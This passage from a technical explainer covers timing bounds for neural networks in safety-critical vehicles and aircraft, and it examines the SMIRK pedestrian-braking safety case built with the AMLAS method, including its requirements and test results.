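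How hard the bound is to find depends largely on the hardware. On a certified aircraft computer, the network would run on ordinary processor cores, where engineers can inspect every instruction. In a car, it would typically run on a graphics processor (GPU), which is far faster but has closed software libraries and undisclosed scheduling rules.

### Two ways to find the worst case

Static analysis finds a bound on running time without running the program. A tool reads the compiled code, divides it into blocks of instructions that always run together, and maps the possible jumps between blocks. It needs a maximum number of repetitions for every loop. The tool then uses a model of the processor to find the most clock cycles each block can take, and searches for the path through the program with the highest total. The bound holds for every possible input if the processor model and the loop limits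 are correct.

The ACAS Xu networks suit this method because they are plain feed-forward networks, whose loops have fixed lengths. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs always needs n × m multiplications. Suppose each multiplication takes at most 20 cycles, including the addition and the time to fetch the weight from memory. One pass through an ACAS Xu network, with its 13,000 weights, then takes at most 260,000 cycles, plus a little for the ReLUs. At 100 million cycles per second, that is 2.6 milliseconds, so about 380 passes fit between two advisories.

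The 20 cycles is the difficult number to determine in this calculation. Processors keep copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and fetching a weight from there may take one or two cycles instead of dozens. If the tool cannot determine whether a weight will be in the cache, it must assume the slow case. Cores that share a memory also delay each other by an amount that depends on what the others are doing.

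The alternative is to run the program many times and measure. In the simplest version, engineers take the longest time they observe and add a margin. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, criticize such margins, for example a 50% buffer, because engineers add them without knowing where the real safety limit lies. A more careful version fits a statistical curve to the slowest runs and extends it to times that nobody has observed. If a fraction p of the runs take longer than a threshold u, and the excess times follow an exponential curve with mean σ, then

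P(T > t) = p · exp(−(t − u)/σ)

If 1% of runs exceed 20 milliseconds, by 1 millisecond on average, then only one run in a billion should exceed 20 + ln(10⁷), or about 36 milliseconds.

This estimate assumes that the measured runs are representative of those in service and that the slowest runs all follow the same curve. Suppose that one run in a million triggers an event in the operating system and takes 90 milliseconds. A test of 5,000 runs has a 0.5% chance of including such a run, so the curve will almost certainly not account for it. At 30 images per second, such a run would occur about once every nine hours of driving.

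Engineers also try to create the worst conditions during the test. For memory, they usually load the other cores with programs that bypass the cache on every access. Carletti (2025) warns that this may not be the worst load on modern processors, in which case the measured maximum is too low. Even a good measurement may not hold for another device. *Managing Timing Uncertainties in Worst-Case Design of Machine Learning Applications* reports that manufacturing variations make chips of the same model series run at different speeds, with examples from recent Intel processors and an NVIDIA board.

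### From a trained network to analysable C code

Machine-learning software normally runs a network through a large general-purpose library, which is hard to analyse. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) proposed translating the trained network into simple C code instead, and running it on a processor with predictable timing. De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues developed this approach for aviation in *ACETONE* (2022). Their framework generates C code from the description of a trained feed-forward network, and the static analysis tool OTAWA then bounds the code's execution time. The code must preserve the original network's behaviour so that evidence about the trained model still applies to the program on the aircraft.

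The translation is deliberately simple. ACETONE reads the network's layers from a standard file and sorts them so that each layer comes after those whose output it needs. It then fills in a C template for each layer with its sizes, and the generated code stores the layer's results in preallocated arrays. An engineer can trace every piece of the generated code back to a layer of the network.

The first version used only one core, which limits the size of the network. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, spread the work over several cores. They chose ordinary cores because they think aviation is moving to multi-core processors but is not yet ready for dedicated accelerators such as GPUs. Their program assigns each layer to a core and fixes the order of computation before the flight. When one core needs a result from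 another, it waits for a flag in shared memory. They bound the total running time by adding up the time bounds of the layers on each core and, wherever one core has to wait for another, continuing from the total for the slowest core.

The test network was based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with parallel branches. The bound on its running time fell by only 8%, from 29.0 billion cycles on one core to 26.8 billion on four. Two early layers that the framework cannot split account for 83% of the single-core bound, and each of the four cores computes both in full. The bound for the part with parallel branches fell by 46%.

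Aït-Aïssa and colleagues wanted to use a Texas Instruments board with four ARM cores, but OTAWA has no model of it, so they calculated the bounds for a simpler ARM processor. The Texas Instruments board therefore has no proven bound. The network took 2.42 billion cycles on one of its cores and 2.22 billion on all four, but they point out that these measurements can't be compared with the bounds. They also did not analyse interference between the cores, and instead assumed a margin for it on every layer. When all four cores read the input at once, reading it took 3.4 times as many cycles. One small layer took about 500,000 cycles in nine out of ten runs and about a million in the other, so nine runs could easily have missed the slowest case.

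*Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device*, a Danish study from outside aviation by Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, gives both a bound and a measurement on the same processor. They used a similar tool chain for a network of about 3 million parameters that removes background noise from speech, and ran it on Patmos, a research processor designed to make timing easy to analyse. The static tool gave a bound 2.25 times the measured time.

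| Network | Proven bound | Measured time | Same processor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet type, one core (Aït-Aïssa and colleagues) | 29.0 billion cycles | 2.42 billion cycles | no |
| GoogLeNet type, four cores (Aït-Aïssa and colleagues) | 26.8 billion cycles | 2.22 billion cycles | no |
| Speech network, one core (Cerioli and colleagues) | 64.4 million cycles | 28.6 million cycles | yes |

The data cache accounts for 57% of the speech network's bound. The tool could not determine the address of any of the 1.74 million data accesses it counted, so it treated them all as cache misses, at 21 cycles each. Many of them probably hit the cache in practice, but the tool would need more information about the program to prove it.

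A proven bound can still be too long. On the test processor, which runs at 80 million cycles per second, the bound is 0.8 seconds and the measured time is 0.36 seconds. Cerioli and colleagues report that the network meets its deadline, but this is hard to reconcile with live sound. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, the network would receive a new frame every 16 milliseconds. The GoogLeNet type is also too slow. Even at a billion cycles per second, it would need more than two seconds for one image, while the car in the emergency braking example had 0.33 seconds for everything.

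### The same network on a graphics processor

A GPU is fast because it runs thousands of small calculations in parallel. The main processor sends it a kernel, a short program to run on many data items, and carries on with other work. According to *Security and Safety Aspects of AI in Industry Applications* (2022), a scheduler on the GPU then distributes blocks of this work among the computing units. A static analysis would need the scheduler's rules, which manufacturers do not publish in full. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) gives a method for bounding the completion time of a job made of many interdependent kernels, but notes that the closed hardware makes timing analysis more pessimistic.

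A GPU can have very steady timing in ordinary use. Swami (2026), in *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, ran MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, on the GPU and then the main processor of an NVIDIA Jetson board, in a medical-device setting that required a result every 100 milliseconds. On the GPU, the network took 10.6 milliseconds on average, and 99% of runs took less than 11, even with other programs running. On the main processor, it averaged 14.5 milliseconds when nothing else was running. With a 25% load from other programs, the average rose to 33.4 milliseconds, a third of the time allowed, but the slowest 1% of runs took at least 111 milliseconds. At ten results per second, that is a missed deadline about every ten seconds. The outputs stayed the same throughout, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

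The two versions also differed in software and numerical precision, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the hardware. Swami's result also does not prove a bound for the GPU. Adding up to four other networks on the GPU made no difference in these tests, but *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) found considerable interference on a closely related board. Its tests ran each network at the highest rate it could sustain, which loads the GPU much more heavily than ten small images per second.

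To find that rate, Martín and colleagues increased the number of images per second until a run overran its time slot, then confirmed the highest rate without overruns in three batches of a thousand runs each. This is a reasonable experimental method but weak evidence for a safety case. If 3,000 independent runs produce no overruns, the true overrun rate could still be as high as one in a thousand, at 95% confidence. For their largest network, which processed 33 images per second, that could mean one overrun every 30 seconds.

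Martín and colleagues then ran a second network on the same GPU and counted overruns in the first. On a large data-centre GPU, dividing the hardware into partitions with separate computing units and memory nearly eliminated overruns for a medium-sized network, though some remained for larger ones. The Jetson boards do not support these partitions, but they have a software feature that reserves computing units for each network while leaving the memory shared. On the smaller Jetson, this did not protect the first network from overruns. The two networks together drew about 20 watts, the board's limit, and the GPU cut its clock speed to about half. The problem largely disappeared on a bigger board with a 50-watt limit. A timing analysis of the program alone would not have predicted the slowdown. They conclude that current GPU mechanisms cannot guarantee complete predictability in all situations.

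SAFEXPLAIN, a European project on machine learning in cars, trains and spacecraft, studies such effects on NVIDIA's Orin, the chip family on the Jetson boards. The project's official report up to March 2024, *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*, published on the EU's research portal CORDIS, describes an analysis of the chip and suitable configurations as a basis for real-time guarantees, but does not yet report a guarantee. The project's later work concentrates on statistical estimates. Its publications listed on CORDIS include a 2025 paper by Blau Manau and colleagues on detecting rare groups of slow runs hidden in the tail, like the 90-millisecond runs in the example above. In SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025), a supervision component monitors the quality of perception and a health manager oversees the software, but the car drives in a simulator.

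In aviation, a developer must also identify how programs on the same processor can interfere with each other. The European guidance, AMC 20-193, covers multi-core processors, and *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures* (2024) extends the analysis to accelerators. The analysis starts with a description of the platform and its configuration. Engineers use this description to build a formal model and look for possible interference. Bounding the effect of interference is harder than finding its source, especially if the manufacturer does not disclose how the shared parts work.

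### From one network to the whole chain

In the braking example, where a car is travelling at 70 km/h and a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the whole chain from camera to brakes must finish within 0.33 seconds. The table divides up this time for a camera that takes 30 images per second. Swami measured the inference times on the main processor at 25% load; one column shows the average and the other the 99th percentile. The remaining figures are illustrative.

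| Stage | Typical time | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | 17 ms | 33 ms |
| Exposure and readout | 15 ms | 30 ms |
| Transfer and preparation of the image | 10 ms | 15 ms |
| Inference | 33 ms | 111 ms |
| Tracking | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Planning | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 120 ms | 150 ms |
| Total | 210 ms | 369 ms |

In the typical case, the car has more than 100 milliseconds to spare. In the slow case, it hits the pedestrian at about 13 km/h. If inference took 11 milliseconds, as it does on the GPU, the slow total would be 269 milliseconds and the car would stop in time. The network's average speed is the same in both columns of the test report, and the developers could not tell from it which of these outcomes to expect.

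Adding up the slow cases for each stage is pessimistic if delays occur independently, because the stages are unlikely to all be slow at once. But delays often occur together, since a busy processor slows down inference, tracking and planning at the same time. Handovers between stages can also add delays. If tracking starts every 30 milliseconds on its own timer and a detection arrives just after the start, the detection waits almost 30 milliseconds to be processed. Developers therefore need to bound the waiting times between stages as well as the running time of each stage.

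### Accuracy at the moment of the answer

Developers usually measure accuracy and speed separately. They score each detection against the image it came from, although a moving pedestrian will have changed position by the time the detection is ready. Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed a combined measure called streaming accuracy in *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020). At each moment, the test compares the detector's latest finished answer with where the objects are at that moment, even if the detector is still working on a newer image.

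For example, suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide walks across the road at 1.5 metres per second, and the detector takes 200 milliseconds to process an image. By the time it outputs a box, the pedestrian has moved 30 centimetres. The detected box and the true one share 20 centimetres of the 80 they cover together, an overlap of 25%. Tests commonly require at least 50%, so this output counts as both a missed detection and a false detection, even if the box was perfect for the original image. Just before the next output arrives, the old one is 400 milliseconds out of date and the boxes no longer overlap.

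In the experiment that introduced streaming accuracy, an accurate but slow detector scored 38.0 on the usual measure of average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, but only 6.2 on the streaming version. The researchers raised the streaming score to 17.8 by using a faster detector, better scheduling, tracking and a forecast of where objects would be. These figures reflect the detectors and GPUs of 2020, but the comparison still shows why the detector with the highest average precision may be a poor choice for a moving car. Streaming accuracy is also an average over many objects and moments, so a detector can score well and still occasionally give an answer much too late.

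### Whether every overrun is a failure

Traditional safety engineering requires a program to meet its deadline on every run. Control engineers can then design the steering or braking as if the computer were always on time, and software engineers only have to prove that it is. If either team changes its part, the other can keep its proof as long as the deadline stays the same.

Xu and colleagues consider this requirement increasingly unrealistic. On modern hardware, execution times have a long tail, and a true upper bound is hard to find. A cautious bound forces developers to reserve computing power that the system almost never needs. They also argue that a missed deadline matters much less during steady driving than during a sharp manoeuvre. They would rather prove how far the vehicle can stray from its intended path if some deadlines are missed.

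Such a proof needs a rule about the pattern of misses, as in the weakly hard systems mentioned earlier. A typical rule allows at most m misses in any k consecutive runs. With m = 1 and k = 5, the program may miss its deadline on runs 3 and 8, but not on runs 3 and 6, because runs 2 to 6 would then contain two misses. A limit on the average, such as one miss in five, would be much weaker, since it would allow twenty misses in a row among a hundred runs. Xu and colleagues instead count the deadlines that the program must meet, in this case at least four in any five consecutive runs.

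They also use a simpler rule that limits only consecutive misses. Suppose a car has drifted 0.6 metres from the centre of its lane and must stay within 1 metre. A steering correction that arrives on time halves the deviation, while a missed correction lets it grow by 20%. After two misses, the deviation is 0.86 metres, and the next on-time correction reduces it to 0.43. Since this is less than 0.6, the same argument applies to later misses, and the car stays within its limit as long as it never misses more than two corrections in a row. A third consecutive miss would take it to 1.04 metres, which is outside the limit.

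The result also depends on what the system does after a missed deadline. In this example, it sets the steering command to zero, so the car makes no correction. It could instead repeat the last command, which may be better in a long bend but worse when the road straightens. Developers also have to decide whether to stop the late calculation and start the next one on time, or let it finish and skip the next run.

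Tolerating two misses relaxes the timing requirement, but the developers must still show that the rule holds, which requires proving a bound on how long a disturbance can last. In Swami's heaviest test on the main processor, at least a quarter of the runs took longer than the permitted 100 milliseconds, and the average was 104. If the system stopped each late run under such a load, it could go many runs in a row without a result. The power limit that Martín and colleagues found would also affect consecutive runs.

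The lane example also does not carry over directly to emergency braking, because a lane-keeping system corrects small errors continuously, whereas a pedestrian may step out only once. The rule would have to fit into the 0.33 seconds available and count the images in which the detector misses the pedestrian.

### Slow and fast driving models

Vision-language models take in camera images and produce text as well as driving decisions. Unlike feed-forward networks, they run in a loop, generating text piece by piece, and each piece requires another pass through much of the model. If reading the images takes 50 milliseconds and each piece of text takes 5, an answer of 10 pieces takes 100 milliseconds and one of 100 pieces takes 550. The length of the answer depends on the scene, so developers can bound the running time only by limiting the length, which may cut off the reasoning in the complicated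 situations that need it.

These models have become much faster. In October 2025, NVIDIA reported a latency of 99 milliseconds in road tests of its Alpamayo-R1 model. That would fit comfortably within the braking budget above, but a measured latency does not bound the slowest run.

Another approach is to pair a slow model with a fast one. DriveVLM-Dual, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the car maker Li Auto presented in 2024, uses a vision-language model to interpret the scene and propose a rough path. A conventional system then refines the path at a much higher rate. Xu and colleagues describe a similar division between a small network in the vehicle and a larger one in a data centre. The larger network's outputs are more accurate but arrive late and sometimes irregularly.

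In such a design, the slow model can recognize roadworks ahead and suggest a lane change, and a half-second delay does little harm. If a pedestrian steps into the road, the same delay would exceed the whole time available. The fast system therefore has to brake without waiting for the slow model and discard advice that is too old. The slow model then doesn't have to meet the emergency deadline, but the fast system still needs a timing bound and evidence that it recognizes pedestrians.

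## Pedestrian emergency braking: a complete published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published what they believe is the first complete and fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, warns against using it in a real vehicle. Anyone can download the code, requirements, test reports and 185 gigabytes of images, so outsiders can trace each requirement to the test that is meant to support it.

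### From the radar to the brakes

SMIRK has a radar and a camera. The radar tracks objects ahead, and a program calculates each object's time to collision (TTC), the time until impact if the car and the object keep their present motion. For a pedestrian standing 60 metres in front of a car at 70 km/h, the TTC is 3.1 seconds. Once the TTC falls below 4 seconds, the program passes the latest camera image to the detector, a neural network called YOLOv5s with about 7.5 million parameters. The network processes the image in a single pass and draws boxes around possible pedestrians, each with a confidence value. SMIRK accepts a box if its confidence is at least 0.448.

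The detector may mistake another object for a person, so a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the box to 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of its original size, and then reconstructs it. Because it has practised only on training images, it reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly. The program compares the n original pixel values x with the reconstructed values x′:

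e = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

If e exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as out-of-distribution and does not brake. Otherwise, it applies a few rules to check that the detection is physically plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not flying. If the detection passes, the car brakes with full force.

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image. That version showed promise in recognising fog or nightfall, but a single odd object changed too few pixels to stand out. They got better results by cropping the image to the detected box and stretching it to the proportions of an average pedestrian. The check was still so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

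When the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This is sensible if the object is a traffic cone, but if it is a person, the check has turned a correct detection into a missed one. SMIRK also never rechecks an object it has rejected, so later images cannot correct the error.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages. Each stage ends with a written argument that supports a claim with narrower claims, and supports those with evidence. Developers go through the stages as they build the component, and return to an earlier stage when a test reveals a problem. The full method involves 34 documents, datasets and other items.

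| Stage | Purpose | SMIRK's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the learned component | Two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for no reason |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements on the model | Six performance and four robustness requirements |
| 3. Data | State what the data must contain, then generate and check it | 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, 100 with geometric shapes |
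| 4. Training | Train the model and test it internally | YOLOv5s, trained on three human figures and tested on two others |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that played no part in its development | Tests on three further figures, led by a different company |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system and test the whole | 38 driving scenarios and a log of known errors |

In the first stage, the developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but judged that the driver could usually still brake. They rated unnecessary braking as slightly less severe but almost impossible for the driver to counteract, so they needed requirements against both hazards.

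The top claim of the safety case is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the operational design domain (ODD). The case explicitly assumes that the hazard analysis produced the right requirements, which AMLAS leaves to the safety process for the whole vehicle to establish. One supporting claim is that the model's requirements are a valid translation of the system's, and another is that the model meets its requirements.

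The evidence for the translation is a formal inspection. Reviewers from the partner organisations read the requirements separately, then met to compare the problems they had found. The overlap between reviewers' lists gives an estimate of how many problems remain. If one reviewer finds 20 problems and another 15, with 10 on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. They have found 25, so an estimated 5 remain. The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find. The SMIRK inspection led to two additional requirements, that the detector should work for pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

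### Turning the aim into numbers

SMIRK's top-level requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. No detector is right every time, so the developers set limits on how often theirs may fail. The detector must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres and miss at most 7% within 50 metres. It may produce false detections in at most one image per thousand. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss the pedestrian at most once. It must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres and process at least 10 images per second.

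SMIRK's top speed is 70 km/h, at which a car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds. Borg and colleagues consider any gain in reaction time from processing more than 10 images per second negligible.

The rule about sequences is stricter than the 7% limit. If the component misses each image independently with probability p, then the chance of at most one miss in five images is

(1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

For p = 7%, this gives 69.6% + 26.2%, or about 95.8%. To reach 99%, the component can miss no more than about 3.3% of images. If misses are not independent, even a low miss rate may not be enough. For example, if the component misses all five images in 15 of 1,000 sequences and makes no other errors, it misses only 1.5% of images but fails the rule.

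Most of these requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). The 93% figure appears in the AMLAS guidance as an example, without a derivation. Borg and colleagues adopted it and then confirmed, first in a feasibility study and later in tests, that SMIRK's detector could reach it, but this does not show why 93% should be safe enough.

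According to Hawkins and colleagues, developers can base the acceptable risk on an existing system, a standard or the judgement of experts and users. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines how to derive a requirement for a stop-sign detector. The derivation starts with the number of signs that a careful and competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs along the way gives an acceptable probability of missing each one. The camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance then determine how many images of each sign the detector must get right. The resulting requirement is 95% of images within 80 metres, but the paper gives no figures for the earlier steps.

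The step from whole encounters to single images is the hardest to justify. A car at 70 km/h takes 2.6 seconds to get from 80 to 30 metres away from a pedestrian, and SMIRK's camera takes about 25 images in that time. If the detector misses the pedestrian in 7% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all 25 is about 10⁻²⁹. If it instead misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image, perhaps because of their clothing, the car fails to brake for 7 people in every 100. Both detectors find pedestrians in 93% of images. The sequence rule excludes the second detector but would still accept one that misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every image.

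### A road with at most one pedestrian

The developers chose a very narrow ODD to make a complete safety case feasible. SMIRK drives on a single-lane asphalt road with clear markings, between open green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

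Using a simulator removes most of the specification problem. Its catalogue contains eight human figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. A pedestrian is any figure from this catalogue, so nobody has to decide how to label a wheelchair user or a mannequin. The simulator also identifies exactly which pixels belong to each figure.

The restrictions also determine what the car should do. A simulated pedestrian never stops or turns, so anyone on a collision course will be hit unless the car brakes. On a real road, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second is still 6 metres from the point of impact when the TTC is 4 seconds, and will often stop at the kerb, which would make full braking at that moment a false activation.

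A safety case for this ODD no longer applies when fog comes in or a second person appears. SMIRK does not warn the driver when this happens, because the autoencoder examines only objects that the detector has already reported. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* include a later extension with 104 sequences in which several pedestrians cross, but new images alone are not enough to widen the ODD. For example, the developers justified never reconsidering a rejected object on the grounds that only one object ever appears.

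### What the image tests found

The developers used different figures in each of the three datasets, so the detector could not pass the final test by recognising someone from its training. The 208,884 verification images show a woman in business clothes, the boy, the construction worker, and some cubes and pyramids. They are weaker evidence than the same number of independent images would be, because all the pedestrian images come from 1,848 scenarios with only three figures, and consecutive images are nearly identical.

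A detection counts as correct only if the detected box and the true one overlap by at least 50%, the measure used earlier for streaming accuracy. For distant people, a difference of a few pixels can change the result. With SMIRK's camera, a child 1.2 metres tall and 80 metres away is about 14 pixels high and 5 wide. If the detector places its box two pixels to one side, the boxes share 3 of the 7 columns they cover together, an overlap of 43%. This counts as a false detection, although braking would be correct. In another example, the detected box is smaller than the true one and the overlap is only 30%, probably because a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm makes the true box much larger.

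The table compares the verification results with the requirements as written. A window is any run of five consecutive images.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
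| Windows with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row understates performance because the calculation divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. A perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. The complete component found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that show one within 80 metres.

On its own, the detector produced too many false detections. Roughly half were pyramids, and half were children detected with too little overlap. The autoencoder rejected every geometric shape and reduced the false detections from 330 to 23, but it also rejected more than 2,700 correct pedestrian detections.

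Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but their test allowed repeated misses in 3% of windows, while the written requirement allows only 1%. The complete component had repeated misses in 2.3% of windows, so it passes the test but fails the requirement. The detector alone exceeds the limit for false detections, so neither version meets every written requirement.

The misses are also far from independent. The complete component misses about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If these misses were independent, only about 0.4% of windows would contain two or more misses, a sixth of the actual share.

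The developers also reported results for slices (subsets) of the data. The table gives the number of misses in some of these slices, at all distances up to 100 metres.

| Slice | Images | Misses, detector alone | Misses with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Boy | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Anyone touching the edge of the image | 1,031 | 165 | 226 |

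Nearly all the misses of the boy occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. The construction worker is a more serious problem. The detector found him almost every time, but the autoencoder rejected him in more than 2,500 images, probably because the figures in its training data wore casual or business clothes. The published counts imply that the complete component missed him in about 9% of images within 50 metres, above the 7% limit. This matters because construction workers are part of the ODD and quite likely to be standing in a road. The average over all three figures hides the problem. Borg and colleagues checked only the boy separately against the limits, as they considered him the most difficult case.

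The detector also missed 16% of pedestrians who were only partly in the picture. These 165 misses equal its total number of misses within 50 metres, so almost every nearby pedestrian it missed was apparently entering or leaving the camera's view. The tests include no pedestrians partly hidden behind vans, because the ODD has no vans.

### From 2,430 combinations to 25 scenarios

To test the whole system, the developers varied six properties: the pedestrian's starting side, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed. Each property had three to six values, giving 3 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 5 × 3 = 2,430 combinations. They reduced this number with pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values, such as "child" and "fast car", in at least one scenario. This finds faults that depend on one or two properties, but can miss faults that depend on three.

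The 25 scenarios cannot cover all pairs, although Borg and colleagues say they do. The six appearances and five directions alone form 30 pairs, and each scenario contains only one of them. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it produced the worst result.

SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting her. If it had braked from the start at 8 m/s², the deceleration in the earlier braking example, it would have hit her at about 3.4 metres per second. The radar may have reported her late. The test results show no delay before braking, but they measure the delay from when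 the radar first reports a TTC below 4 seconds, so a late report would not add to it. Both scenarios passed because the test required only that SMIRK brake.

SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes, and it also passed when the developers repeated all the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. Only four of the original 25 scenarios include the construction worker, so these tests could easily have missed the autoencoder's problem with him. The median time to process an image was 22 milliseconds and the maximum was 51.6, well within the 100 allowed. These times were measured on a Python program in a simulation, so they don't establish an upper bound for a car's computer.

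### What the simulator left out

Borg and colleagues' first lesson is about negative examples, the images or parts of images that do not show a pedestrian. Photographs of real roads include trees, shadows and dustbins, from which the detector learns what a pedestrian is not, but a simulated scene contains only what a script puts there. The developers had to add images of cylinders to the training data before the detector could tell people from simple shapes. The perfect result for cubes and pyramids is therefore weak evidence that the detector would reject dogs or advertising posters with people on them. How to specify negative examples for simulated data is still an open question.

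The second lesson is that teams need training to interpret detection results. SMIRK's developers spent considerable time agreeing on what the error counts meant, because newcomers could not see how a detected pedestrian could be a false detection. They eventually used "ghost braking" for unnecessary braking and kept "false positive" for errors in single images.

The third concerns the score used to choose which version of a trained model to keep. YOLOv5's default score gives 90% of its weight to an average over ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, so it favors models that draw very precise boxes. SMIRK's developers used only the 50% threshold because it was easier to explain. A team could also include fairness between groups in the score. Borg and colleagues advise the whole team to agree on the score because it affects which errors remain in the final model.

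The simulated radar was also crude. All pedestrians returned the same radar signal, and all shapes returned the signal of a simple sphere. More realistic signals might have changed the system results. Members of the team had found in earlier work that similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators. The team expects SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, but thinks the data and deployment stages would change the most.

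### Guidance and methods since SMIRK

ISO published its AI specification for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 with guidance on AI components, from safety requirements and data to monitoring in operation. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported. In 2025, however, they wrote that it was still an open question how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements.

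Their version of AMLAS also expands the deployment stage. Developers log their assumptions about the hardware and the environment, and check whether these still hold in service. For example, if the car's computer stores the network's weights with lower precision than the training computer, they have to repeat the verification tests on it. In a hospital project that used AMLAS for a system supporting prostate cancer diagnosis, problems in use revealed hazards missing from the original analysis, which the developers then revised. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes templates for safety cases that developers update whenever the model changes or tests reveal new behaviour. It focuses on generative AI, but retraining a pedestrian detector also makes earlier test results out of date.

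Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address the problem that one average can hide a weakness. Their method divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and estimates the detector's performance separately for each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

E = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The added numbers represent one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a situation without data starts at 50%. The uncertainty, u = 2 / (r + s + 2), shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it splits each observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80%, a missed pedestrian counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

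Herd and colleagues tested this with a newer YOLO detector on 10,000 images of real traffic. These are some of the results for detecting people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.08 |

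The overall rate of 65% is not comparable with SMIRK's 98%, because it includes people who are far away or largely hidden. The rates for individual situations are more informative than this average, which has very little uncertainty but doesn't show that the detector found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. With so few cases, the true rate there could plausibly be between about 10% and 44%. The developers could collect more images in fog or exclude these conditions from the ODD. CUBICS also estimates an overall rate of 65% when it combines the situations, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the simple average, because it accounts for the situations with little data.

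The method finds only weaknesses that match its categories. Exposing the problem with the construction worker would have required dividing SMIRK's results by clothing, not only by weather and time of day. But each additional property multiplies the number of situations. Ten properties with three values each produce 59,049 situations, most of which would have hardly any data. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that failures can cluster within a situation, that the detector's performance may drift over time, and that the estimate leaves out conditions nobody has listed. The method also counts a missed person in the distance the same as one directly in front of the car.

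### Arguing for a decision already made

Critics object that people who write safety cases start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for evidence to support it. A well-known example is the safety case for the British Nimrod patrol aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

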